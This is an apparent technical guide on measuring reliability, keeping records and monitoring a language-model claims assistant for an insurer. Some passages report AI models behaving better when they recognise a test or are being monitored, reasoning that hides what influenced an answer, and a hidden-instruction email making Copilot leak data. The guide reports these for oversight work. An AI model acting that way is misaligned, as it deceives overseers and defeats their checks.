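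An agent's chance of success can vary widely from one problem to another. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents on 500 software problems, ten times for each of 12 set-ups. One agent solved 34.4% of the problems on a single try, 52.9% at least once in five tries and 15.5% on all five. If it had the same 34.4% chance of solving every problem on each try, it would solve 88% at least once in five tries and 0.5% on all five. So the agent solved some problems reliably and others hardly ever, and on about 37% of them five tries would give a mixture of successes and failures.

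Each set-up's overall score also varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst runs. A three-point improvement that a supplier advertises from one run may therefore be only run-to-run variation.

As with reworded questions, a steady overall score can hide changes in individual results. *AgentLens* (2026) ran the same coding agent five times and got an average quality score of 67 out of 100, with a standard deviation of less than one point. The agent passed 15 of the 32 test scenarios every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web development agents, 11.5% of 980 tasks changed between pass and fail across two runs at temperature zero. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) ran eight agents three times each on program optimisation. Their overall scores had standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points, and the same agents finished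 first, second and last in every round. A benchmark can therefore be good enough for choosing between agents but give little indication of whether the chosen agent will handle a particular job the same way twice.

A model's score on a single task can vary widely between runs. On one office workflow in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another, while a Doubao model scored 0.10 on all three runs. Someone who saw only the Qwen model's 0.10 run would have thought the two models equally bad at the task.

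Easy tasks have this problem too. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. The questions come in 136 families of four closely related versions, and a model passes a family only if it answers all four correctly across repeated attempts (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). The top five averaged 86% on that measure.

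Two attempts at each of four versions make eight answers, so if the errors were independent, the score would have dropped from about 97% to 78% (0.97⁸). It dropped only to 86%, so the errors must be concentrated in certain questions, as with assistant B. Indeed, 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception, which matters to an insurer whose assistant reads photographs of damage. The 86% isn't an estimate for everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four attempts. The exam therefore contains more questions that models tend to get wrong than ordinary use would.

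Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over about two years, the newest of which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found that accuracy had improved much more than reliability. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The evidence is fairly narrow, since it comes from 165 general tasks and 26 customer service tasks. But the most common rule violation in customer service was a wrong charge or refund, which an insurer would worry about.

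### Forecasting from near misses

The rule of three uses only passes and failures, so a claim that nearly went wrong counts the same as one that passed easily. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a five-step method that uses near misses to forecast failures that didn't occur in the test.

1. For each test query, estimate the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour, either by sampling many answers or from the model's token probabilities.
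2. Convert each probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate what share $S$ of all queries would score higher than each. The top score out of 1,000 corresponds to a share of roughly one in 1,000.
4. Fit a straight line, $\ln S = a\psi + b$, through these ten points.
5. Extend the line to a share of one in $n$, where $n$ is the number of queries the system will get in use, and convert the score back into a probability.

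The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, for which $\ln S$ is roughly a straight line.

Suppose the insurer tests 1,000 valid claims. The claim at the one-in-100 mark has a 0.01% chance of wrongful rejection, and the one at the one-in-1,000 mark has a 1% chance. The score rises by 0.69 between the two, and along the line it rises by the same amount for every further tenfold increase in claims. The forecast chance for the worst claim is then 10% among 10,000 claims, 32% among 100,000 and 56% among a million. Adding up the chances along the line gives roughly 60 wrongful rejections per million claims. If the insurer had instead run each of its 1,000 claims once, it would probably have seen no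 failures, and it could have concluded from the rule of three only that there would be fewer than about 3,000 per million.

Jones and colleagues tested the method by using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for 10,000 to 90,000. They mostly forecast how likely Claude models were to give out dangerous chemical or biological information. For the worst query, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so some forecasts must have been off by far more than a factor of ten. These forecasts were for the probability that a model would produce one exact sentence, which is usually tiny. In a smaller test that counted any useful instructions, the average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5.

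Developers can use these results to judge that a problem is likely after release, but not to certify a failure rate of one in a million. The simulated deployments were also at most 1,000 times larger than the tests, so nobody has checked the method at the scale of billions of queries.

The forecast also assumes that use will resemble the test. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) imagine a dangerous prompt that occurs once in 100 million. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none of these, while a deployment of ten billion would contain about 100. If results on ordinary prompts don't indicate how the model behaves on the dangerous kind, extrapolating from them won't predict that behaviour. The problem also occurs with real prompts. For all eleven models they tested on user messages marked as toxic, the method underestimated the highest chance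 of a reply that began with an offensive word.

The proposed remedy is to train the model so that its worst failures follow the line. This training cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, but an insurer that rents its model through an API generally can't train it this way.

Another approach is to make failures more common and then correct for the increase. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) creates an unsafe version of a model, samples its answers and reweights them. If a harmful answer is 100 times more likely from the unsafe version than from the original, it counts as a hundredth of a failure. The paper reports estimates of probabilities around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method requires access to the model's internals.

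Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate rare failures using only the model's answers. They search in stages, finding, for example, the worst tenth of prompts and then the worst tenth of those, so that three stages reach the worst one in 1,000. Because their prompts come from an artificial distribution, they warn against reading the results as failure rates in deployment. The method is therefore better for comparing models than for setting the insurer's budget.

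### From an estimate to a release threshold

Whether a failure rate is acceptable depends on what each failure costs and how often someone catches it in time. If the system handles $N$ cases a year, an uncaught failure costs $L$, someone catches a share $c$ of failures, and the insurer will accept an average yearly loss of $B$, then the highest acceptable failure rate is

$$p_{\max} = \frac{B}{N(1-c)L}$$

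The table applies this to 100,000 claims a year and an acceptable loss of €100,000 for each type of failure. The costs and catch rates are invented.

| Failure | Cost if uncaught | Share caught | Highest acceptable rate | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless referral to a claims handler | €20 | 0% | 5% | 60 |
| Rejection of a valid claim | €2,000 | 50% | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| Bank details in a letter to the wrong person | €50,000 | 20% | 0.0025% | 120,000 |

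The insurer can manage 3,000 tests, but 120,000 is more than a year's claims. It would do better to catch more misdirected letters. If a simple program compares each recipient with the policy record and blocks 99% of misdirected letters, the acceptable rate rises to 0.2% and the insurer needs only 1,500 clean tests.

The insurer also has to test the catch rate. To say with 95% confidence that no more than 1% of misdirected letters get through, it would need to plant about 300 and have the program block every one, by the rule of three. Human reviewers are harder to test, since they may be more careful when they know about the trial. The claims that confuse the assistant may also confuse the reviewers, in which case a catch rate measured on easy errors will be too high.

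The definition of "failure" can also change the estimate. *Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* multiplied each model's failure rate by its expected volume of use, and found that the ratios between models changed when "failure" included gibberish or a missing refusal. The insurer should therefore write down its definition before the test.

Using the 95% upper bound everywhere in this calculation makes the result more pessimistic than 95%, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out, because it combines several such bounds. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative", because cautious bounds can lead to bad decisions. For example, an assistant with no errors in 300 tests has an upper bound of 1%. An insurer that treats this bound as the assistant's error rate will keep human claims handlers who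 are known to get 0.5% of claims wrong, even though the assistant may well be better. If the insurer starts out thinking every error rate is equally likely, it should expect a rate of about 0.33% after those tests. It should also use any evidence it has from similar systems.

Average losses are a poor guide to disasters, however. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most failures of AI agents are benign but a few are catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues also calculate risk as the probability of a violation times its severity, but they keep it out of their overall reliability score so that good results elsewhere can't hide it. They cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Nobody could demonstrate that by testing alone, since it would take three billion hours without a catastrophic error. For the insurer's worst failures,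 a hard limit, such as giving the assistant no access to bank details, is better than a tolerated rate.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations require minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a pilot to full use. They also warn that people can game such scores, and that a passing score could become an excuse to release an agent too early.

### Where these estimates fail

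All of these estimates apply only to the mix of claims in the test. If the insurer starts to cover houseboats, its 3,000 error-free house claims put no bound on the error rate for houseboat claims. The insurer can test those separately, but it can't test for a kind of failure that nobody has thought of.

Fraudsters are a different problem because they don't send random claims. Suppose one wording in a million gets any claim paid. Honest customers sending 100,000 claims a year would use it by chance about once a decade. A fraudster testing 10,000 wordings a day on the same model through the supplier's API would find it in about 100 days on average, and could then use it in every claim. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that adversaries may adapt to the model in this way, but their forecasts don't cover it. Red teaming, in which testers search for inputs that cause failures, is more useful here.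 However, Eshra and colleagues point out that it shows how a model fails but not how often, so the insurer needs both red teaming and forecasts.

A model may also recognise a test, perhaps because the claims are too tidy or the customers have obviously made-up names, and behave better than it would in use. More test runs won't fix this, and an extreme-value forecast would extrapolate from the good behaviour. The insurer can make its tests harder to recognise by using real claims in their usual format. It can also run the assistant on incoming claims while claims handlers still make every decision, and compare its error rate there with the rate in the test. A large gap would be a reason to delay release, even though a change in the claims could also explain it. Finding no gap is reassuring about common errors but provides very little evidence about an error that occurs once in 10,000 claims.

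## Keeping records that can explain an output later

Even a well-tested assistant will get some live claims wrong. When a customer complains, the insurer has to work out what happened, and it can reconstruct much of that only from records it saved at the time.

### Which kinds of opacity records can cure

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016) distinguishes three forms of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, lack of technical expertise, and opacity that arises from machine learning itself and the scale at which people use it. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) describes the opacity of machine learning as a mismatch between how humans and algorithms understand the world.

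Records help most when secrecy is what prevents an explanation. If the insurer saves its instructions and software versions, an investigator with access to them doesn't have to rely on anyone's memory. But the insurer can't save what its supplier won't reveal, such as how the developer trained the model, so it has to negotiate for that information in the contract. Most customers lack the expertise to understand a log full of version numbers, but the insurer can pay someone to read it and write a plain summary.

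The model is so complex that the insurer could save every number it computed and still not have a reason for the decision. But a record can preserve what someone would need to rerun the claim later with one fact changed and see whether the decision changes.

### What to record

A usable record of one output has at least nine parts.

| Part of the record | A question the insurer can't answer without it |
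|---|---|
| Input | Did the customer say when the damage happened? |
| Retrieved documents | Which version of the policy did the assistant use? |
| System instructions | Had someone at the insurer told the assistant to reject such claims? |
| Model version | Had the supplier changed the model since the last test? |
| Settings | Could a random draw have produced this verdict? |
| Software build | Did the insurer's own code cut off the end of a long message? |
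| Tool calls and their results | Did the policy look-up fail or return another customer's policy? |
| Output | What did the assistant write before anyone edited the letter? |
| Human action | Did a claims handler check the verdict or just accept it? |

Each part of the record also needs a time and a claim number, or nobody can put the parts together. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends a similar list, and storing the inputs and outputs of every component as well as the model's. A guide from Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), lists 19 typical fields, including error rates and attempts at unauthorised access.

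System prompts are easy to lose because engineers edit them often and may overwrite the old version. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI attributed this to a change to the system prompt, in a statement that Ezell and colleagues cite. Records of the conversations alone would not have revealed that cause.

Retrieved text can disappear too. Researchers showed in 2025 that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) warns that such manipulated text may exist only briefly and recommends recording the source of all retrieved data.

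The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that teams tend to offer an organisational chart as evidence of human review, when they need to name the reviewer and specify the reviewer's authority, what triggers their intervention and how they escalate a case. The insurer should also save what was on the claims handler's screen, since nobody can fairly blame a handler for missing a document that the software didn't display.

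### One rejected claim, with and without the record

Suppose a storm damages a customer's roof in March. The insurer's assistant rejects the claim because the roof is too old, and the customer complains in July. The insurer has kept only the verdict and the letter, so an engineer runs the claim again, and this time the assistant approves it. The rejection may have been due to random variation in the model's output. The supplier may also have updated the model since March, or someone may have edited the instructions or the policy database. The insurer can apologise and pay, but it doesn't know what to fix or how many other claims it has wrongly rejected.

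With a full record, the engineer can see that the look-up tool returned the 2023 policy wording, which excludes roofs more than 20 years old. The customer's policy uses the 2025 wording, which has no such exclusion. A colleague corrected the database in May, so the claim now passes. The claims handler accepted the rejection without opening the policy. The engineer then searches the other records for the same mistake and finds 140 more claims to reopen.

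Nobody had to look inside the model to find this out. A careful person given the wrong policy wording would have rejected the claim too. Many failures that people blame on the "black box" probably have equally ordinary causes, but people can't tell without records.

### Replaying, explaining and justifying

Replaying an output means making the system produce it again from the same inputs. Explaining it means identifying what caused it to differ from another output. Justifying it means showing that the decision was right under the policy and the law.

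An insurer may be able to reproduce, explain or justify an output without being able to do the other two. A deterministic assistant may repeat a wrongful rejection 1,000 times without revealing the cause. An engineer may trace a fraud flag to the customer's postcode, which explains the flag but hardly justifies it. If a policy plainly excludes flood damage, a claims handler can justify rejecting a flood claim without knowing how the model reached its decision.

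A customer who appeals a decision mostly wants a justification, so a person should write one from the policy and the facts of the claim. Replaying the request is useful mainly for diagnosis, and an insurer that uses an API can't count on it to reproduce the output. The supplier may have retired the model, and even if the version is the same, other customers' requests can change the output. The insurer should therefore save the original output instead of planning to regenerate it.

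### How feature attribution works

Feature attribution divides a model's output among its inputs. Suppose the fraud classifier gives a typical claim a score of 0.10 and one customer's claim a score of 0.71, just above the 0.70 threshold for an investigation. This claim is unusual because the bill is high, it is the customer's second claim this year, and the policy is new. A high bill or a second claim adds 0.50 to the score, but both together also add only 0.50. A new policy adds 0.11.

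Occlusion replaces one fact at a time with a typical value and measures how far the score falls. With a typical bill, the score stays at 0.71, because the second claim still adds 0.50. The score also stays at 0.71 if the engineer removes the second claim and leaves the high bill. With an older policy, the score falls to 0.60.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, start from the typical claim and add the unusual facts one by one, in every possible order. The value of fact $i$ is the average rise in the score when it is added:

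$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\big[f(B_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}) - f(B_i^{\pi})\big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of facts, $\pi$ is an order, $B_i^{\pi}$ is the set of facts that come before $i$ in that order, and $f$ is the score when only the facts in a given set are unusual. Three facts can be ordered in six ways. The high bill comes before the second claim in three of these orders and adds 0.50 each time. It adds nothing in the other three, so the high bill's value is 0.25.

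| Fact | Occlusion | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| High bill | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second claim this year | 0 | 0.25 |
| New policy | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Occlusion identifies the new policy as the only fact that matters, while Shapley values rank it last. Both calculations are correct, because the methods answer different questions. Occlusion finds the single change that would have spared this customer an investigation, which is probably what the customer wants to know. Shapley values divide the whole gap of 0.61 between this claim and a typical one among the facts, which is more useful to an engineer checking whether the classifier relies on sensible ones. An insurer could play down an embarrassing fact by choosing its method after seeing both results, so it should choose the method beforehand and record it with the result.

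The result also depends on what counts as typical. If every extra €100 on the bill added 0.05 to the score, a €900 bill would add 0.30 compared with a typical €300 claim, but only 0.05 compared with a typical €800 claim for a burst pipe. The calculation gets harder with more facts. Twenty facts can be ordered in more than two quintillion ways, so software usually samples some of the orders, and the values can then vary a little from run to run.

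For a language model, the "facts" are words or sentences. The insurer can delete a sentence from the customer's message and see whether the verdict changes, but it has to run both versions many times to tell whether a difference is due to chance. The shortened message may also be unlike anything a real customer would write, and then the model's response to it is weak evidence of how the model handles real claims.

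### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning is useful as an explanation only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model arrived at its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets three conditions for this. The reasoning must be sufficient to determine the answer. It must be complete, meaning that it includes everything in the prompt that affected the answer. It must also be necessary, meaning that changing the reasoning changes the answer. If it isn't necessary, the model may have taken its answer straight from the prompt and written a rationalisation.

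Researchers often test whether a model's stated reasoning is complete by planting a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question with and without the hint, which might be a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the remark. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, the reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

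Young then tested the same six types of hint on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions. Depending on the model, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases. This rate depended more on the training method and model family than on size. For hints that exploited the model's tendency to agree with the user, the average was only 53.9%. This is a problem for a claims desk, because customers nearly always say which verdict they want.

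These percentages are rough, since the results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points when Young applied three automatic classification methods to the same 10,276 cases. A simple keyword count found acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. The insurer should therefore save the reasoning as well as the letter, and ask whether its supplier provides the full reasoning or only a summary.

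Reasoning that mentions an improper influence is much stronger evidence than reasoning that mentions none. Suppose something improper, such as the customer's nationality, affects 100 out of 1,000 rejections, and the reasoning mentions it in 40 of those 100 and in none of the other 900. Of the 960 rejections with no mention, 60 are still improper, so the lack of a mention lowers the chance of an improper influence only from 10% to about 6%. If the reasoning mentioned 90% of such influences, the lack of a mention would lower the chance to about 1%. An insurer can't tell how strong this evidence is without measuring how often its own assistant's reasoning mentions improper influences when they are present.

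According to the research reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer right, although models can also keep writing long after reaching an answer. If the assistant has to add up six invoices and subtract an excess, the arithmetic it writes down is probably the arithmetic it used. I would not expect the same of its written reasoning about whether the customer seems honest.

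The insurer can test a stated reason by changing the factor cited as decisive and checking whether the answer changes accordingly, a method described in *Position* (2026). The claims handler did much the same by correcting the dates on the burst pipe claim. The claim was rejected again, which showed that the dates weren't the whole cause.

Written reasoning may be less useful in future models. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study at OpenAI, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that some kinds of training make models better at controlling what their written reasoning contains. They expect written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more capable. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reports that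 visible reasoning is becoming less dependable. The insurer should therefore repeat its tests of the reasoning whenever it changes models.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers study a model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. They can train a probe, a small classifier, to detect a particular piece of information in those numbers. They might find that the customer's postcode is still present in the activations when the assistant reaches its verdict, even if the reasoning never mentions it. To find out whether the postcode affected the verdict, they then have to alter those activations and see whether the verdict changes.

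Investigators can also block some of the paths that information takes through a model. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* uses this technique to compare the model's normal answer with its output when information from the prompt can reach the answer only through the written reasoning. A large difference suggests that the reasoning left something out. Such experiments can support or refute a specific suspicion, but they don't fully explain why a particular claim failed.

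They also require access to the model's internals, which API customers normally don't have. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers give investigators secure access to the same model version and software environment after severe incidents. An insurer that runs an open-weight model can do the work itself if it has the specialists, but a dispute over a kitchen floor would rarely justify the expense.

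Saving all the activations would be wasteful. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers, and each produces 8,192 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, that is about 1.3 megabytes per token, or 2.6 gigabytes for a claim of 2,000 tokens. Activations for 100,000 claims would take up about 260 terabytes, whereas the text would fit on a memory stick. If the insurer keeps the input and the exact model, it can recompute the activations, with small rounding differences, for the few claims that need them.

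### What the AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs must make it possible to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces from a distance. Their logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the Act doesn't specify which data to record, as the appliedAI Institute points out.

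Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. Article 26 puts the same duty on deployers. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control, so the insurer may not have to keep a log that exists only on the supplier's servers. Financial institutions that must document their internal governance under EU financial services law keep the logs as part of that documentation.

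These duties apply from December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page. The list includes pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance but not household claims, so the insurer's assistant is probably exempt. The insurer would still be unwise to keep less than the Act requires of others. Six months is also short. If the customer with the damaged roof had complained in October instead of July, the insurer could already have deleted the record.

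### Privacy and confidentiality

A claim record may contain photographs of someone's home, bank details and remarks about an illness. It also contains claims handlers' names and working times, and the handlers may reasonably see recording these as surveillance. Some of the contents are commercially sensitive, because a fraudster who obtained the logs could learn which wordings get a claim paid.

Replacing names with codes doesn't solve the problem. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cites research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data protected this way. The AI Act's logging duties don't override privacy law either, as the amended text that the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) published in July states that data protection law still applies to personal data processed under the Act.

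The insurer can reduce the conflict by splitting each record in two. The model version, settings, software build and document identifiers contain little personal information, so the insurer can justify keeping them for longer. The customer's message, the photographs, the reasoning and the letter go into a separate encrypted store with an earlier deletion date. In the roof example, the document identifiers alone would have been enough to find the other 140 claims.

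The insurer can also keep fewer full records. If it pays 90,000 of 100,000 claims, it could keep the full text for the 10,000 it doesn't pay and a random 5% of those it does, a total of 14,500. The random sample would let it estimate how often it pays claims wrongly, but the insurer would lose the detail of most individual payments. The timing of past complaints is a sensible guide to how long to keep the full text. If 95% of complaints arrive within a year, limits of three months and ten years would both be hard to defend.

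Suppliers limit how long they keep records. In 2025, Ezell and colleagues reported that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing unless the law required it. Such an agreement keeps customers' data off the supplier's servers but leaves the insurer's own log as the only record.

Few people should be able to open the full records. AESIA recommends recording who opened each one, when, from where and with what permission. It also says that someone must authorise and document every deletion. A court may order the disclosure of records involved in legal proceedings, and AESIA says nobody may destroy these without permission.

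A record is also weak evidence if the insurer could have altered it after the complaint. *Beyond Predictable Paths* lists tamper-resistant storage of such large logs as a problem that still needs research. A cheap partial remedy is to compute a hash of each record, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character, and give the hash to an outside party on the day of the decision. The outside party learns nothing useful about the customer, and the insurer can later prove that the record has not changed since that day.

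## Planning who monitors what, and when they act

By default, nobody looks at the insurer's records until a customer complains. The insurer should therefore write a monitoring plan before release. The plan should cover what the assistant should do, which signals would show that it has stopped doing so, who checks each signal and how often, what result requires action, and who may stop the system. Organisations often leave out the last part. A participant asked "If anything is found, who can act on it?" at a 2025 workshop on AI monitoring held by NIST, the US standards agency.

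### What there is to monitor

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitoring into six categories. For each category, the table gives an example for the insurer and an obstacle from the report.

| Category | What the insurer might check | An obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Are the verdicts still right? | The correct answers often arrive late, cost a lot or never arrive |
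| Operations | Do the policy look-up and the supplier's API respond? | Logs are scattered across many systems |
| Human factors | Do claims handlers check verdicts or just accept them? | People ignore pop-up surveys, or only the unhappy ones answer |
| Security | Has a fraudster found a wording that gets any claim paid? | A model may behave differently when someone is monitoring it |
| Compliance | Do rejection letters give the reasons the law requires? | Rules keep changing and differ between countries |
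| Large-scale impacts | Do some groups of customers give up on valid claims? | Incident reports miss harm spread thinly over thousands of people |

The report is based on three workshops and 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted participants' remarks and passages from the papers by theme. This method can show that practitioners run into a problem, but not how common or damaging it is. NIST chose whom to invite to the two smaller workshops, and worked from notes instead of recordings. The attendance figures for the three workshops add up to 216, although the report gives a total of over 250. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected the subject, but the difference could also reflect who attended. The report includes no tests of monitoring methods, so the insurer can use it as a checklist but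 not as a guide to what works.

### Who knows what

No single organisation can see everything the plan needs to cover. The developer knows how it trained and tested the model. The supplier knows when it changed the model or the serving software, and it may notice that many customers' requests started failing on the same night. Only the insurer knows which rejected claims turned out to be valid. Rao and colleagues cite earlier work on this split, including the point that developers don't know how customers use their models unless a deployer monitors that use and tells them.

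Suppose the assistant starts rejecting valid claims for storm damage after the supplier changes the model. The supplier sees normal traffic, because an incorrect "reject" looks the same as a correct one. The insurer sees more rejections, but there was a storm last week, so it expects more claims and more unusual ones. Either could find the cause quickly with the other's information.

The insurer and the supplier may have good reasons not to share information. Logs can contain personal data that the insurer is not legally allowed to pass on, and the supplier may have promised other customers confidentiality. But the insurer can report a rise in wrong verdicts without sending any claims, and the supplier can say when it made a change without revealing what it changed. The contract should require both disclosures, with a deadline and a named contact on each side.

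The insurer may also not know how its own staff use AI. Workshop participants mentioned employees who use AI services through personal accounts or devices. If claims handlers paste difficult claims into their own chatbots, none of the insurer's signals will cover that use.

### A one-page plan

The plan below is for an assistant that handles about 2,000 claims a week and normally rejects 5% of them. About 2% of those rejections are wrong. The thresholds are invented, but an insurer could derive real ones from its pre-release tests.

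| Expected behaviour | Signal | Who checks, and when | Threshold | First action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few rejections are wrong | A second opinion on 50 random rejections | Senior claims handler, weekly | 5 wrong | Send all proposed rejections to claims handlers |
| The rejection rate is steady | Number of rejections | Claims manager, daily | 30 in a day or 130 in a week | Review 50 more rejections within a day |
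| Letters go to the right person | Reports of misdirected letters | Security officer, at once | 1 letter | Stop all automatic letters |
| The policy look-up works | Failed look-ups | Engineer on call, continuously | 1% in an hour | Send affected claims to claims handlers |
| Verdicts stay the same between approved changes | Verdicts on a fixed set of old claims | Engineer, daily | More changes than in the release test | Ask the supplier what changed |
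| Claims handlers catch errors | 20 planted wrong verdicts | Head of claims, monthly | Fewer than 10 caught | Cut caseloads and retrain |
| Similar customers get similar treatment | Complaints that the insurer upholds | Compliance officer, monthly | 3 with the same cause | Search the records for more cases |

The senior claims handler should give the second opinion without seeing the assistant's verdict, since people tend to agree with a verdict they have already seen. If 2% of rejections are wrong, a weekly sample of 50 will reach the threshold of 5 errors by chance about once in six years. If the share rises to 10%, the sample will reach it in 57% of weeks.

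A higher alarm threshold reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real changes. With 2,000 claims a week and a 5% rejection rate, the insurer expects 100 rejections, with a standard deviation of about 10. If it sets the alarm at 120, chance alone will trigger it in about 2.5% of weeks. That seems tolerable for one signal, but an insurer with 20 such signals would get about 25 false alarms a year, and staff would probably learn to ignore them. Raising the threshold to 130 cuts this to about two a year.

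The higher threshold also delays alarms about real faults. Suppose a fault adds 20 wrong rejections a week, raising the average to 120. An alarm set at 120 would go off after about two weeks on average, after some 40 customers had been wrongly rejected. An alarm set at 130 would take about five weeks, and more than 100 customers would have been wrongly rejected by then. The random sample partly makes up for this delay, because it measures errors directly instead of inferring them from a count.

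How often someone should check depends on how quickly the harm builds up. A bad edit to the policy database might make the assistant reject an extra 200 claims a week, or about 29 a day. With a weekly check and two days to respond, the fault could affect almost 260 customers. A daily check and a one-day response would limit that number to just under 60. For a fault this large, a day's rejections would nearly always exceed 30, so a daily count is enough to catch it.

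### Who may stop the system

The duty manager and a named deputy should each be able to stop the assistant at any hour without asking permission. If the only person who can stop it has a savings target that depends on it, the insurer has created a conflict of interest. Restarting the assistant is less urgent, so it can require two people and a written account of what they fixed.

The insurer also needs people to take over from the assistant. If each claim takes a claims handler 15 minutes, stopping the assistant completely adds about 500 hours of work a week. An insurer that has cut its claims staff to the minimum can't handle that work without a long queue, so its managers will hesitate to stop the assistant even when they should.

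Partial stops are much less disruptive. Sending only the proposed rejections to claims handlers takes about 25 hours a week, and honest customers whose claims the assistant accepts still get their money on time. The insurer should plan these partial stops in advance and build a switch for each, because engineers are unlikely to improvise a safe one during a late-night incident.

### How far to trust monitoring tools

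Many companies sell software that collects signals, draws dashboards and sends alarms. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 sources on such monitoring, 37 of them academic and the rest mostly vendors' websites and preprints. Of the 78 that presented an approach or tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 reported only offline or controlled tests, and nine evaluated monitoring in live production.

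The review excluded approaches that practitioners had neither developed nor used and that had no evidence of real-world deployment, so laboratory prototypes can't explain most of this gap. A better explanation is that 39 of the 94 sources were tool websites, where few people would expect a formal evaluation. A tool without a published evaluation may still work, and its vendor may have tested it privately, but a buyer can't tell how many faults it misses. The evidence is especially thin for generative AI, where most of it comes from vendors and other non-academic sources.

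None of the sources monitored a whole system, from the incoming data to the effect on the business. Naveed and colleagues divide a system into five layers, and only eight sources covered four of them. In the insurer's case, a tool that monitors only the model would miss a database that returns the wrong policy, and the model would appear to work properly while it rejected valid claims. Only two sources monitored concept drift, in which the correct answer for the same input changes. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), an earlier review of 136 studies by largely the same team, found that tools for technical matters such as accuracy and drift were more mature than those for responsible use. The insurer can therefore expect less help with fairness than with failed look-ups.

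An insurer that relies on such a tool should test it as it would test the assistant. Engineers can plant faults (such as an outdated policy document, a broken look-up or a different model version) in a copy of the system and check whether the right person gets an alarm. If they plant 30 varied faults and the tool catches them all, the insurer can be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 10% of faults like those. The drill also measures how long the insurer's own staff take to respond, which a vendor's test can't do.

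Most of the automation that Naveed and colleagues found was for observing a system, detecting problems and reporting them. People still did much of the work of setting up monitors, investigating alarms and responding. Software can detect failing look-ups at 3 a.m., but if the plan names no one to act at that hour, no one will respond until morning.

### Legal duties before and after an incident

The EU's AI Act requires providers to monitor high-risk systems even if nobody has been harmed. Under Article 72, the provider must write a monitoring plan and systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. Deployers may supply some of that data.

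Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system in line with the provider's instructions and to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the national authority without undue delay. The deployer therefore needs to decide beforehand who can stop the system. Financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in EU financial services law.

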